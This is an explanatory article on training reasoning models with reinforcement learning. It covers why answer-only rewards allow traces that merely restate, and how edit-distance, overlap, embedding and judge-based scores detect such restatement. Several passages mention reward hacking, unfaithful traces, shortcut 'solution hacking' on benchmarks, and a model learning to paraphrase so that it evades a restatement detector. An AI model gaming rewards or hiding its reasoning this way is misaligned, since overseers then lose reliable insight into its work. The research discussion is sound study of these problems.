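# Rewarding informative reasoning and detecting restatement in language models trained by reinforcement learning

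## Why rewarding only the answer permits reasoning that adds nothing

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out some working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question. A standard way to improve this working is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the most common set-up, the program checks only the final answer, so a trace that derives the answer earns the same score as one that states it twice. The second trace consists of restatement, which is text that repeats the final answer, the question or an earlier step without adding information.

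### The training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one version of the loop in detail. The researchers started with a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and put each question into a template asking for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program checked each final answer against the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code against test cases. It also rewarded use of the tags, giving this the same weight as correctness. An optimiser then updated the policy (the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training), adjusting its parameters to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less. Each step covered 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024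 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the trace or its steps. DeepSeek's accuracy reward is an outcome reward, and its reward for tags requires only that the tags be present, regardless of what they contain. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, named the general method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR scores responses with a checking program, where earlier practice used a second neural network trained on human preferences.

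The checker's score still has to become a direction for the update. DeepSeek's algorithm for this, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each response with the others to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than its group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. (The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. Neither changes what follows.)

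### Two traces, one reward

Suppose the model writes four responses to the question "A train leaves at 13:05 and takes 75 minutes. When does it arrive?" The correct answer is 14:20.

| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes is 1 hour 15 minutes. 13:05 plus 1 hour is 14:05. 14:05 plus 15 minutes is 14:20. | 14:20 | 1 | +1 |
| The train arrives at 14:20. So the arrival time is 14:20. | 14:20 | 1 | +1 |
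| 75 minutes is 1 hour 15 minutes. 13:05 plus 1 hour is 14:05. 14:05 plus 15 minutes is 14:25. | 14:25 | 0 | −1 |
| It probably gets in around 14:00. | 14:00 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. The trace that works out the answer and the trace that only states it get the same advantage. The third trace is correct until its last line, but it gets the same negative advantage as the guess. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this case, in which training penalises the good steps along with the bad one.

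Under an outcome reward, GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) within a response the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove this in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. All rewards before the end are zero, so the reward still to come, counted from any token, is the final reward. The advantage is that reward minus the group's mean reward, which GRPO computes once per question, so it is the same for every token. If one step in the middle of a trace produced the right answer, training reinforces the preamble and the filler just as much as that step.

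The original GRPO objective also divides each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a short response affects the update more than a token in a long one. In the table above, the objective would reinforce each word of the bare announcement more than each word of the derivation.

Over many groups, an outcome reward favours whichever way of responding succeeds more often, which need not be restatement. If the model can get the train problem right without working, announcing the answer and deriving it succeed equally often, and training favours neither. On a problem the model cannot solve without working, traces with real working succeed more often, and training favours them. That is probably what happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with more checking and more alternative approaches, though nobody rewarded length or checking.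 The pressure towards useful reasoning is indirect, and it disappears where the model no longer needs the reasoning. This may be common. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found that RLVR often leaves traces that the model does not use.

An obvious remedy is to reward the steps. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version in which a separate model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. With sensible scores, the first line of the third trace above would get a larger advantage than the last. But step rewards can lower accuracy considerably for a given amount of computation. Singh and colleagues tested a method that scores a partial solution by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. The continuations made up 91% of all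 generated tokens. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy ended 14.3 percentage points below outcome-only GRPO when both had generated the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points below at equal training time. The experiments used small models and measured accuracy, so they don't show whether step rewards make traces more informative.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The researchers did add one small process reward to the later DeepSeek-R1, for the proportion of words in the target language, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese within single traces. This reward made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

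### What restatement costs

The most obvious problem with reasoning that adds nothing is that it wastes computation. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, a response could at first reach 32,768 tokens and each training step covered 512 responses, so a step could generate almost 17 million tokens. A token that repeats the question takes roughly as much computation to generate as one that helps solve it, and so does a token written after the model has reached the answer.

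Restatement also makes learning noisier. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that uniform credit wastes part of the update on uninformative tokens and dilutes the signal at the decisive ones. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes the problem in terms of variance. If a response's advantage is the sum of what each token contributed, the update for any one token contains its own contribution plus those of all the other tokens, which can outweigh it in a long response. The more filler a trace holds, the less the update at any given token has to do with that token. This argument is fairly convincing, but it isn't a measurement, because nobody can observe the individual contributions.

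Reasoning that adds nothing also makes oversight harder. A trace is one of the few places where a person or a monitoring program can look for how a model reached a result. If the trace is "the train arrives at 14:20, so the arrival time is 14:20", an overseer learns only the answer. This matters little for a train time, but it matters more when the model has changed a piece of software and its trace amounts to saying that the change is correct because it works.

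### What counts as restatement

The second trace in the table restates the answer. A trace can also restate the question: "A train leaves at 13:05 and the journey takes 75 minutes. We need to find when it arrives." Or it can restate an earlier step: "13:05 plus 1 hour is 14:05. So one hour after departure it is 14:05."

*Echoes as Anchors* (2026) reports that a trained detector found that 71–86% of traces from three open reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, began by repeating the prompt. This repetition may be useful, since putting it back in helped two reasoning models, though it made no difference to a base model without reasoning training. So a sentence can help the model that writes it even if it adds no information to the question, which is a reason to be careful about penalising every repetition.

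Repeated steps can also be hard to classify. "14:20 minus 75 minutes is 13:05" uses the same numbers as the derivation, but it is a check that would have exposed a wrong sum. In a trace in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model stops with "Wait, wait", writes the original equation again and starts squaring both sides a second time. This looks like repetition, but a second pass adds something if it could have produced a different result from the first.

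Restatement is easy to confuse with length. A trace could convert the departure time into minutes after midnight (785), add 75 to get 860, divide by 60, and get 14 hours and 20 minutes. This takes more steps than necessary, but each line adds something new, while the bare announcement is shorter and adds nothing.

When a trace is wrong, as in "75 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, so the train arrives at 14:30", a reader can find the error and fix it because the reasoning is written out. But a trace that only restates a correct answer contains no error, so a checker that looks for false steps will pass it.

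A trace is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Suppose the prompt included a timetable listing the 14:20 arrival, and the model copied the time from there but wrote a trace that worked it out by addition. The trace is informative, since anyone can follow the addition and confirm the result, but it is unfaithful because the model didn't get its answer that way. A trace can also be uninformative without being unfaithful, as when a model produces 14:20 in one step and writes only "14:20".

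### Shortcuts in benchmark solutions

Restatement is hard to count, but Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) ran a large audit of a related problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They looked for what they call solution hacking, where the final answer is correct but an essential step relies on guessing, search or recall instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. A method can differ from the reference solution without being a hack, and trying candidates is fine where that is an accepted method and the solution rules out the alternatives.

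In one of their examples, a model had to identify a thallium salt from the percentage of its mass that was metal. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that the 81% figure fitted, and stopped. It never computed the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. The train problem has an equivalent: "Try 14:20. That is later than 13:05, as it should be." Strictly, this is more than restatement because the trace checks that the time is later than 13:05, but 14:25 would pass the same check.

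Ren and colleagues had a panel of language models judge 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest and frontier problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with a separate set of easy problems as a control. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to the easy problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Among answers that were marked correct, GPT-4.1 had the largest flagged share, 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the smallest, 8.2%.

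The panel and experts with doctorates agreed on about 75% of 300 solutions, with the panel missing 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagging 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds. That seems right for the models with high rates, but where shortcuts are rare, false alarms could outnumber misses. A second experiment supports the broad finding. Under the strictest of four prompts, which forbade shortcuts and allowed the models to abstain, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and abstentions rose from none to 22.5%. The share of answers both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from answers that used shortcuts.

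Ren and colleagues suggest that outcome rewards may encourage these shortcuts, because under such rewards guessing and checking always beats giving up. They offer this as a conjecture, "without claiming causality", and name a controlled training experiment as the natural next step. Their comparison of model versions gives mixed evidence. Shortcut rates fell across successive GPT and Gemini releases, and fell for Claude Opus up to version 4.7 before rising in 4.8. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because a version number doesn't reliably indicate how much reinforcement learning went into a model.

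### Informative to whom

"Informative" needs a reader, and there are at least three candidates: the model that wrote the trace, another model, and a person.

An outcome reward depends only on whether a model's reasoning trace leads that same model to the right answer. The blog post *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* says this encourages "self-reasoning", which can reach the right answer in many ways that nobody else could follow. The post proposes training models to persuade a varied set of other agents, on the belief that correct answers are easier to argue for, but it reports no experiment.

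Yu and colleagues measure two of these readings separately. To score causal importance, they cut the trace short and record how much the model's answer changes. To score sufficiency, they remove explicit mentions of the answer from the trace, give it to a second model, and test whether that model reaches the same answer with and without the question.

The two scores can disagree about a single trace. A strong model is sure of 14:20 before it writes anything, so cutting its derivation short doesn't change its answer, and even the careful three-line working is uninformative by the first score. But a second model given the same three lines with "14:20" deleted can still reach the answer by adding 15 minutes to 14:05, so the working is informative by the second score. A trace reading "785, 860, 14 r 20" might be enough for both models, but most human readers wouldn't know what 785 meant.

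## Measuring copied text with edit distance and overlap scores

The simplest way to look for restatement is to compare the trace with the text it might repeat: the final answer, the question or an earlier step. Several scores do this by measuring shared wording. They take little compute, and most need no second model. But restatement means repeating information, and these scores can miss it because two sentences can give the same information with no words in common.

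### Edit distance

The edit distance between two texts, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 for work on error-correcting codes. The edits can apply to characters, words or sentences, and the examples below use words.

Trying every possible sequence of edits would take too long, so the standard algorithm builds the distance up from shorter pieces. Let $a$ be a text of $m$ words and $b$ a text of $n$ words, and let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of $a$ and the first $j$ words of $b$. Reducing $i$ words to nothing takes $i$ deletions, so $D(i,0)=i$. Likewise $D(0,j)=j$. Every other value follows from three neighbours:

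$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{(delete a word)}\\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{(insert a word)}\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c & \text{(keep or substitute a word)}\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. The distance between the full texts is $D(m,n)$. For the answer "the train arrives at 14:20" and the trace "So the train arrives at 14:20", the algorithm fills in this grid:

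| | (nothing) | so | the | train | arrives | at | 14:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| train | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| arrives | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| at | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 14:20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom-right cell holds the distance, which is 1, for the insertion of "so". Long texts tend to need more edits than short ones, so a common step is to divide by the length of the longer text:

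$$d(a,b)=\frac{D(m,n)}{\max(m,n)}$$

A score of 0 means the texts are identical, and 1 is the maximum. "So the train arrives at 14:20" has six words and needs one edit, so it scores 1/6, or 0.17. The restated question "The train leaves at 13:05 and takes 75 minutes" needs two substitutions and four insertions, so it scores 6/9, or 0.67. "55 minutes reach 14:00 and 20 remain" is a step towards the answer and shares no words with it, so it scores 7/7, or 1.0. "Arrival is at twenty past two" only repeats the answer in other words, but it also scores 6/6, or 1.0.

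Edit distance therefore detects verbatim copying, and a low score is good evidence of restatement. But a paraphrase gets the same high score as an insight, so a high score is no evidence of useful reasoning.

### Long traces

Real traces are much longer than the answers they lead to, so the score barely distinguishes traces that copy the answer from traces that don't. If a 200-word trace contains the five-word answer verbatim, turning the answer into the trace takes 195 insertions, and the score is 195/200, or 0.975. A 200-word trace with no words in common with the answer scores 1.0. Every other 200-word trace scores between these two values, because the distance can never be smaller than the difference in length.

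Approximate substring matching fixes this by comparing the answer with only the best-matching stretch of the trace. It changes the grid above in two ways. The top row is all zeros, so skipping the start of the trace adds nothing to the distance, and the result is the smallest value in the bottom row, so skipping the end adds nothing either. Dividing by the length of the answer again gives a score between 0 and 1. The 200-word trace now scores 0/5, an exact match.

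This windowed score ignores everything outside the window, so a trace with 195 words of sound working that ends by stating the answer also scores 0. It helps to also report the share of the trace that the matching stretches cover, which is 2.5% here but would be 100% for a trace that repeated the answer forty times.

### Other scores for shared wording

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or characters. Containment is the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other text. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words (or n-grams) that occur in both texts, divided by the number that occur in either. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) averages three scores to check that a paraphrase is worded differently from the original: Jaccard similarity on words, containment on three-word runs, and containment on five-character runs.

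Containment is the better choice for a long trace because it is 1.0 whenever all the answer's three-word runs occur in the trace, however long the trace is. Jaccard similarity has the same length problem as edit distance. If an answer has five distinct words, a trace with 120 distinct words that contains the whole answer scores 5/120, or 0.04.

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L, a standard score for machine-written summaries, divides its length by the length of each text. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) used word-level edit distance, shared n-grams and the longest common subsequence to judge how closely legal texts followed the passages they cited. It describes the last measure as well suited to finding paraphrases because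 the matching words needn't be adjacent, but this holds only for paraphrases that keep the original words in order. Allowing gaps also makes the score prone to false matches in long traces, where "the", "train" and "at" will eventually appear in the right order.

The table compares the four example sentences with the answer. A low value suggests copying in the two distance columns, and a high value suggests it in the other three.

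| Sentence | Edit distance | Windowed distance | Three-word containment | Word Jaccard | Common subsequence, share of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So the train arrives at 14:20 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| The train leaves at 13:05 and takes 75 minutes | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 55 minutes reach 14:00 and 20 remain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Arrival is at twenty past two | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

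Some columns separate the last two rows slightly, but only because the paraphrase happens to share the word "at" with the answer.

Commercial plagiarism checkers also have trouble detecting paraphrased text. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) ran copied text through automatic paraphrasing tools and then through Turnitin and PlagScan. Turnitin reported average matches of 31% to 74%, depending on the paraphrasing tool, while PlagScan reported 1% and 3% for two of the same tools. Both checkers were more likely to find longer copied passages.

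A model can also repeat its own earlier text, which can be measured without a separate text for comparison. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compresses each response with a program such as gzip and divides the compressed size by the original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a low ratio means a lot of internal repetition. In the paper's experiments, two training methods produced responses of similar average length but clearly different ratios, which supports the earlier point that length and restatement are separate. The ratio is meaningless for very short traces because gzip adds a fixed overhead that can make a single compressed sentence larger than the original.

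*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses a simpler count. It calculates the share of two-word runs that are repeats and the same share for three-word runs, then takes the larger. This detects a model stuck in a loop, but it can miss restatement in different words. For example, "The train arrives at 14:20. So the arrival time is 14:20" scores zero, because no two-word run occurs twice if 14:20 counts as one word.

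### Scores for shared meaning

An embedding model turns texts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual way to compare two lists is their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *IdeaLens* (2026) shows how differently embeddings and n-grams respond to paraphrase. It extracted an outline from each of 1,000 documents and paraphrased it. Only about 3% of the three-word runs in the paraphrased outlines occurred in the documents, but the paraphrased outlines had an average cosine of about 0.76 with the documents and 0.93 with the original outlines.

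An embedding score would probably catch "Arrival is at twenty past two", but also give a fairly high score to any sentence about a train and its times, including sentences that advance the reasoning, because similarity of meaning includes similarity of topic. *More of the same?* (2026), which looked for unoriginal passages in scientific papers, guarded against this by combining several tests. A pair of passages had to reach a cosine of 0.84 and share at least six terms, and those terms had to make up at least a tenth of the smaller passage's vocabulary. The study also excluded pairs that shared any exact run of five words, to keep verbatim copies out of a count meant for similarity in meaning. The researchers chose 0.84 to keep false matches rare and repeated the analysis with thresholds from 0.82 to 0.90. They set the threshold for one embedding model and one kind of text, so it wouldn't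 carry over to reasoning traces.

Entailment models, which estimate whether the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another, have trouble separating restatement from useful reasoning. A test that flags a step if the question and earlier steps entail it would flag every valid deduction, since the premises of a valid deduction entail its conclusion. A stricter test flags two sentences only if each entails the other. This would catch most paraphrases, but it would also flag useful steps in algebra. For example, "x + 3 = 5" and "x = 2" entail each other, even though getting from the first to the second solves the equation.

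A general language model can act as the judge instead. *CoTJudger* (2026) gives a model the question and the numbered steps, and prompts it to list pairs in which the later step repeats the earlier one in meaning or adds nothing important. The judge is told to look beyond exact wording and to give a reason for each pair, so a person can check its verdicts. This is the most flexible of the methods, but it requires a model call for every trace, and the judge's errors are harder to predict than those of an n-gram count.

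Even a perfect detector of repeated meaning would miss some text that adds no information. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) points out that similarity scores are good at finding overt repetition but worse at finding fluent steps that contribute little. For example, "Let us think carefully about how train times work" contributes nothing new, even though it doesn't repeat earlier text. Detecting such a step requires a test for new information, which measures whether the step makes the answer easier to predict.

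### From a score to a detector

Using a score to detect copying requires choosing a unit of comparison, cleaning the text and setting a threshold. Characters work well as the unit when only the form of a word changes. For example, "arrives" and "arrival" differ in only two letters out of seven, but they don't match at all under a word-level score. Characters work poorly for numbers, since "14:20" and "14:25" differ in only one character out of five and a wrong time would count as a near copy of the right one. Words are safer for most reasoning traces, and sentences are convenient for finding which step repeats which.

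Cleaning text before comparing it keeps differences in formatting from hiding matches. Typical steps are lowercasing, removing punctuation, and writing numbers and times in one format, so that "2:20 pm" matches "14:20". *Linking Process to Outcome* also removes code and formulas before it counts repeats. That is sensible for prose, but in a mathematical trace the count would miss an equation that the model wrote five times.

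The next step is to remove passages that quote the question. An answer usually shares words with its question, so any restatement of the question will look partly like a copy of the answer. This is why the restated question in the table above has a windowed distance of 0.40. These passages are best scored separately, because repeating the question sometimes helps the model.

Detectors for quoted questions vary in strictness. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026) studied small models that sometimes repeat a prompt instead of responding to it. They counted an output as an echo only if it began with at least 40% of the prompt's tokens. This rule rarely flags an output wrongly, but they acknowledge that it misses paraphrases, passages copied from later in the prompt, and quotations inside an otherwise normal answer.

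*Echoes as Anchors* uses a looser detector, a small neural network trained on embeddings of the question and the first 32 words of the trace. It can recognise a reworded question, but only at the start of a trace. GPT-4.1 supplied the training labels, and a manual review of 200 labels agreed with more than 96% of them. The detector was right 91% of the time on traces outside the training set.

Choosing the threshold requires traces that people have labelled by hand. Suppose two readers go through 200 traces and agree that 40 of them are mainly restatement. With a strict threshold, a detector flags 30 traces, including 27 of the 40. Its precision, the share of flagged traces that are restatement, is 27/30, or 90%. Its recall, the share of restatement that it finds, is 27/40, or 68%. With a looser threshold, it flags 60 traces, including 36 of the 40, so recall rises to 90% and precision falls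 to 60%. Both figures are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags everything has perfect recall and one that flags only the most blatant copy probably has perfect precision.

The labelled sample has to include traces that the detector doesn't flag, because recall can't be estimated without them. A second labelled set that wasn't used to choose the threshold gives a fairer estimate of precision and recall.

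Precision also depends on how common restatement is. The strict detector above wrongly flags 3 of the 160 good traces. If restatement fell from 20% of traces to 5%, with the same error rates, precision would drop from 90% to about 65%. Training changes how a model writes, so a threshold chosen before a training run needs to be checked again afterwards. This matters more if the score is part of the reward, because the model can then learn to avoid detection by paraphrasing.

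Using two methods in sequence can reduce false alarms. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for assessing the novelty of scientific papers, has a language model compare two papers and propose passages of 30 words or more that look copied or paraphrased. A program then searches the full text of both papers for each proposed passage, ignoring case and spacing. This check removes passages that the model invented, but it can't confirm that one passage paraphrases the other. The system leaves that decision to a human reader.

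### Short answers

The answer to many benchmark questions is a single number, which can appear in a trace by chance. If the answer is one digit and the trace contains thirty digits, each equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, the probability that the answer appears is $1-0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. Digits in real traces aren't random in this way, but they can still match the answer by coincidence. For example, a trace might contain a 5 because the problem mentions five apples.

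Requiring a number to appear with its unit or a phrase such as "the answer is" removes many accidental matches. Checking traces for unrelated questions also helps. If they contain the number nearly as often, its presence is weak evidence of copying.

A good derivation normally ends with the answer, so checking whether the trace contains the answer doesn't distinguish the three-line working for the train problem from the bare announcement. The answer's position is more useful. *APR* (2026) finds where the model's final answer first appears in the trace and measures how much text follows. In its analysis, close to 45% of the trace came after that point, which the researchers took as a sign that models rarely revise a complete answer. They argue that redundancy should depend on when the answer becomes stable, whether or not it is correct, because models also keep writing after settling on a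 wrong one.

Text after the first answer isn't always restatement, though. If a derivation reaches 14:20 and then checks it by subtraction, the check would look redundant by this measure. A short numerical answer may also have appeared earlier for another reason.

### Drafts inside traces

In writing and coding tasks, the trace may legitimately contain most of the answer. Someone who drafts a letter and corrects two faults ends up with a final version that overlaps heavily with the draft. An overlap score would count this as copying.

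*R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately builds traces of this kind. One model writes an answer to an open-ended writing task, and a second model scores it against a list of criteria and comments on it. The first model turns the comments into reflections in its own voice, each identifying a problem and proposing a fix, and then rewrites the answer. The procedure keeps only revisions that raise the score and stops after at most three rounds. In the resulting training example, the trace contains the initial plan, the complete first draft and the reflections, and the final answer is the best version.

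An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these traces scored 80.7 on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, compared with 76.7 when trained on the final answers alone. The traces combine a plan, a draft and reflections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the draft, but it is evidence against treating such traces as waste.

Liu and colleagues also reward the reflections directly during reinforcement learning. A judge model extracts the reflections and gives +1 to each one that identifies a genuine problem, proposes a fix that meets the criteria, and changes the final answer. The rest get −1. Compared with rewarding only the answer, this shortened traces by about 20% and raised the WritingBench score from 82.2 to 83.8.

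The last of the judge's three conditions suggests using edit distance to compare a draft in the trace with the final answer. The two have similar lengths, so the ordinary normalised score works well. If they are identical despite several paragraphs of reflection between them, the reflection changed nothing, though it may still have been a genuine check of a draft that was right the first time. For code, it makes sense to remove the draft program from the trace and examine what is left, such as a plan, a test case or an explanation of a bug.

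### Copying from long prompts

The largest test of an overlap score on reasoning traces measured copying from the prompt. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied seven reasoning models on GSM-Infinite, a program that generates arithmetic problems and hides the relevant facts in a long text full of other numbers. Each problem takes 10 to 20 operations, and the prompts ranged from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Because the problems are generated by a program, the researchers knew exactly which passages were relevant.

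They scored each trace by its overlap rate, the share of its n-grams that also occur in the prompt:

$$\mathrm{Overlap}_n(y\,\|\,x)=\frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1}\mathbf{1}\big[(y_i,\dots,y_{i+n-1})\in\mathcal{N}_n(x)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the trace, $m$ is its length, $x$ is the prompt and $\mathcal{N}_n(x)$ is the set of the prompt's n-grams. The score measures the containment of the trace in the prompt. For long texts, it is much faster to compute than edit distance, which would require a grid of about 1.3 billion cells to compare a 21,000-token trace with a 64,000-token prompt.

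Measured in three-token runs on 8,000-token prompts, overlap ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, and it rose with prompt length for every model. Some of that rise may be due to chance, since a longer prompt contains more runs to match. Ten-token runs are much less likely to match by chance, and at 64,000 tokens more than half of those in Qwen3.5-9B's traces came from the prompt. Okulska and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such long runs. When they forced small models to begin a response with the first five tokens of the prompt, some models copied at least 40% of the prompt in nearly two-fifths of cases, even with prompts they hadn't copied on their own.

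Fang and colleagues then related overlap to accuracy, using ten-token runs from DeepSeek-V3.2 on 64,000-token prompts. Adding up their counts across difficulty levels gives these totals:

| Overlap rate | Traces | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 208 | 55% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 721 | 64% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 105 | 11% |
| Above 0.6 | 16 | 0% |

Accuracy collapses above 0.4, and the average trace grows from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. Below 0.4, moderate copying goes with higher accuracy than light copying at six of the seven difficulty levels. *Echoes as Anchors* reports a similar result for short prompts. On school-level word problems, traces that began by repeating the question were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the others.

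Hard problems might cause both heavy copying and wrong answers, so Fang and colleagues grouped the problems by number of operations. The drop in accuracy above 0.4 appeared in every group, which rules out that measure of difficulty as the explanation, though several groups had only about ten traces between 0.4 and 0.6. A model could still be copying because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Fang and colleagues found that correct traces copied more from the relevant passages and less from the rest. They concluded that the underlying fault is a failure to pick out the evidence, which would make copying largely a symptom.

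Copying can lower accuracy by using up the token budget. Most of the high-overlap traces from two of the Qwen models ran out of tokens before finishing. But this doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, since Claude Opus 4.5 also became less accurate at higher overlap without writing longer traces.

Training gives better evidence, because it changes the copying. Fang and colleagues added two terms to the usual accuracy reward:

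$$R=R_{\mathrm{acc}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{Overlap}_n(y\,\|\,x^{\mathrm{key}})-\beta\,\mathrm{Overlap}_n(y\,\|\,x^{\mathrm{dist}})$$

The first new term rewards copying from the relevant passages, $x^{\mathrm{key}}$, and the second penalises copying from the distracting ones, $x^{\mathrm{dist}}$. The penalty ignores any n-gram that occurs in both kinds of passage. The experiments used three-token n-grams, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.3$. Three Qwen3.5 models were trained for about 100 steps with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, which is related to GRPO but works with whole responses rather than single tokens.

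Of the 3,200 training problems, 2,000 came from programs that mark the relevant passages automatically. For the other 1,200, the researchers picked one to three passages from a web document and had a model write a question answerable from those passages. They kept the question only if a model could answer it using those passages alone.

On benchmarks that played no part in training, the full reward had the highest average score for all three models at both prompt lengths. It beat accuracy-only training by 1.5 to 2.8 points at 32,000 tokens and by 2.1 to 4.6 points at 128,000. Each new term on its own made things worse, as the averages for the smallest model at 32,000 tokens show:

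| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.7 |
| Accuracy only | 78.5 |
| Accuracy and reward for relevant copying | 73.4 |
| Accuracy and penalty for distracting copying | 72.0 |
| All three | 81.3 |

The penalty alone did not help, though it should have if copying distracting text were the main cause of errors. Fang and colleagues suggest that it discouraged useful copying too. Results on Ruler, a test of retrieving facts from long texts, also count against a simple causal link between copying and errors. Accuracy-only training raised the 35-billion-parameter model's score from 81.4 to 93.1, while its overlap fell only from 36.9% to 35.7%. The full reward cut overlap further, to 27.0%, and raised the score to 96.2, but most of the improvement had come with little change in copying.

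An overlap above 0.4 is a good warning sign of errors on this task, but the evidence that copying causes them is much weaker. A more direct test would delete the irrelevant copied passages from unfinished traces, let the model continue, and see whether it got more answers right.

An example in *Copy Less, Ground More* shows the limits of comparing a trace only with its prompt. The task was to find the three most frequent words in a long list of nonsense words. The untrained model copied out the list until it had used all 16,384 tokens, and its overlap with the prompt was 97.6%. After accuracy-only training, the model listed some candidates and then wrote "hldjac" repeatedly until it also ran out of tokens. Its overlap was 0%, so the score missed the loop, which a compression ratio would have detected.

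## When the answer is known before the reasoning is written

Restating the answer is easiest when the writer already has it. This happens when someone justifies a known label, when developers show a model the solution so that it can write training examples, and when they train a teacher model to explain solved problems. Checking the final answer doesn't help in these cases because the writer had it from the start, so a useful score has to measure what the explanation adds to the answer.

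Researchers first studied this problem with rationales, which are short explanations of why a label is correct.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

One way to test a rationale is to see whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer. In 2020, Hase and colleagues introduced a version of this test called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). The observer is a second model, the simulator, which predicts the answer once from the question alone and once from the question and the rationale. A rationale scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference.

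A rationale that just states the answer would score very well on this test, so LAS separates rationales that leak the answer from those that don't. A rationale counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. LAS averages the scores within each group, then averages the two results. Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak and have an average score of 0.5, while the other 20 average 0.1. The plain average is 0.42, but LAS is 0.30 because both groups count equally.

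This reduces the reward for leaking without removing it, since the leaking group still contributes half the score. LAS is also undefined if every rationale leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty.

### Vacuous rationales and REV

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) scores a rationale by how much it adds beyond a vacuous one, which only joins the question and the answer into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." This sentence is enough to predict the answer but gives no reason for it.

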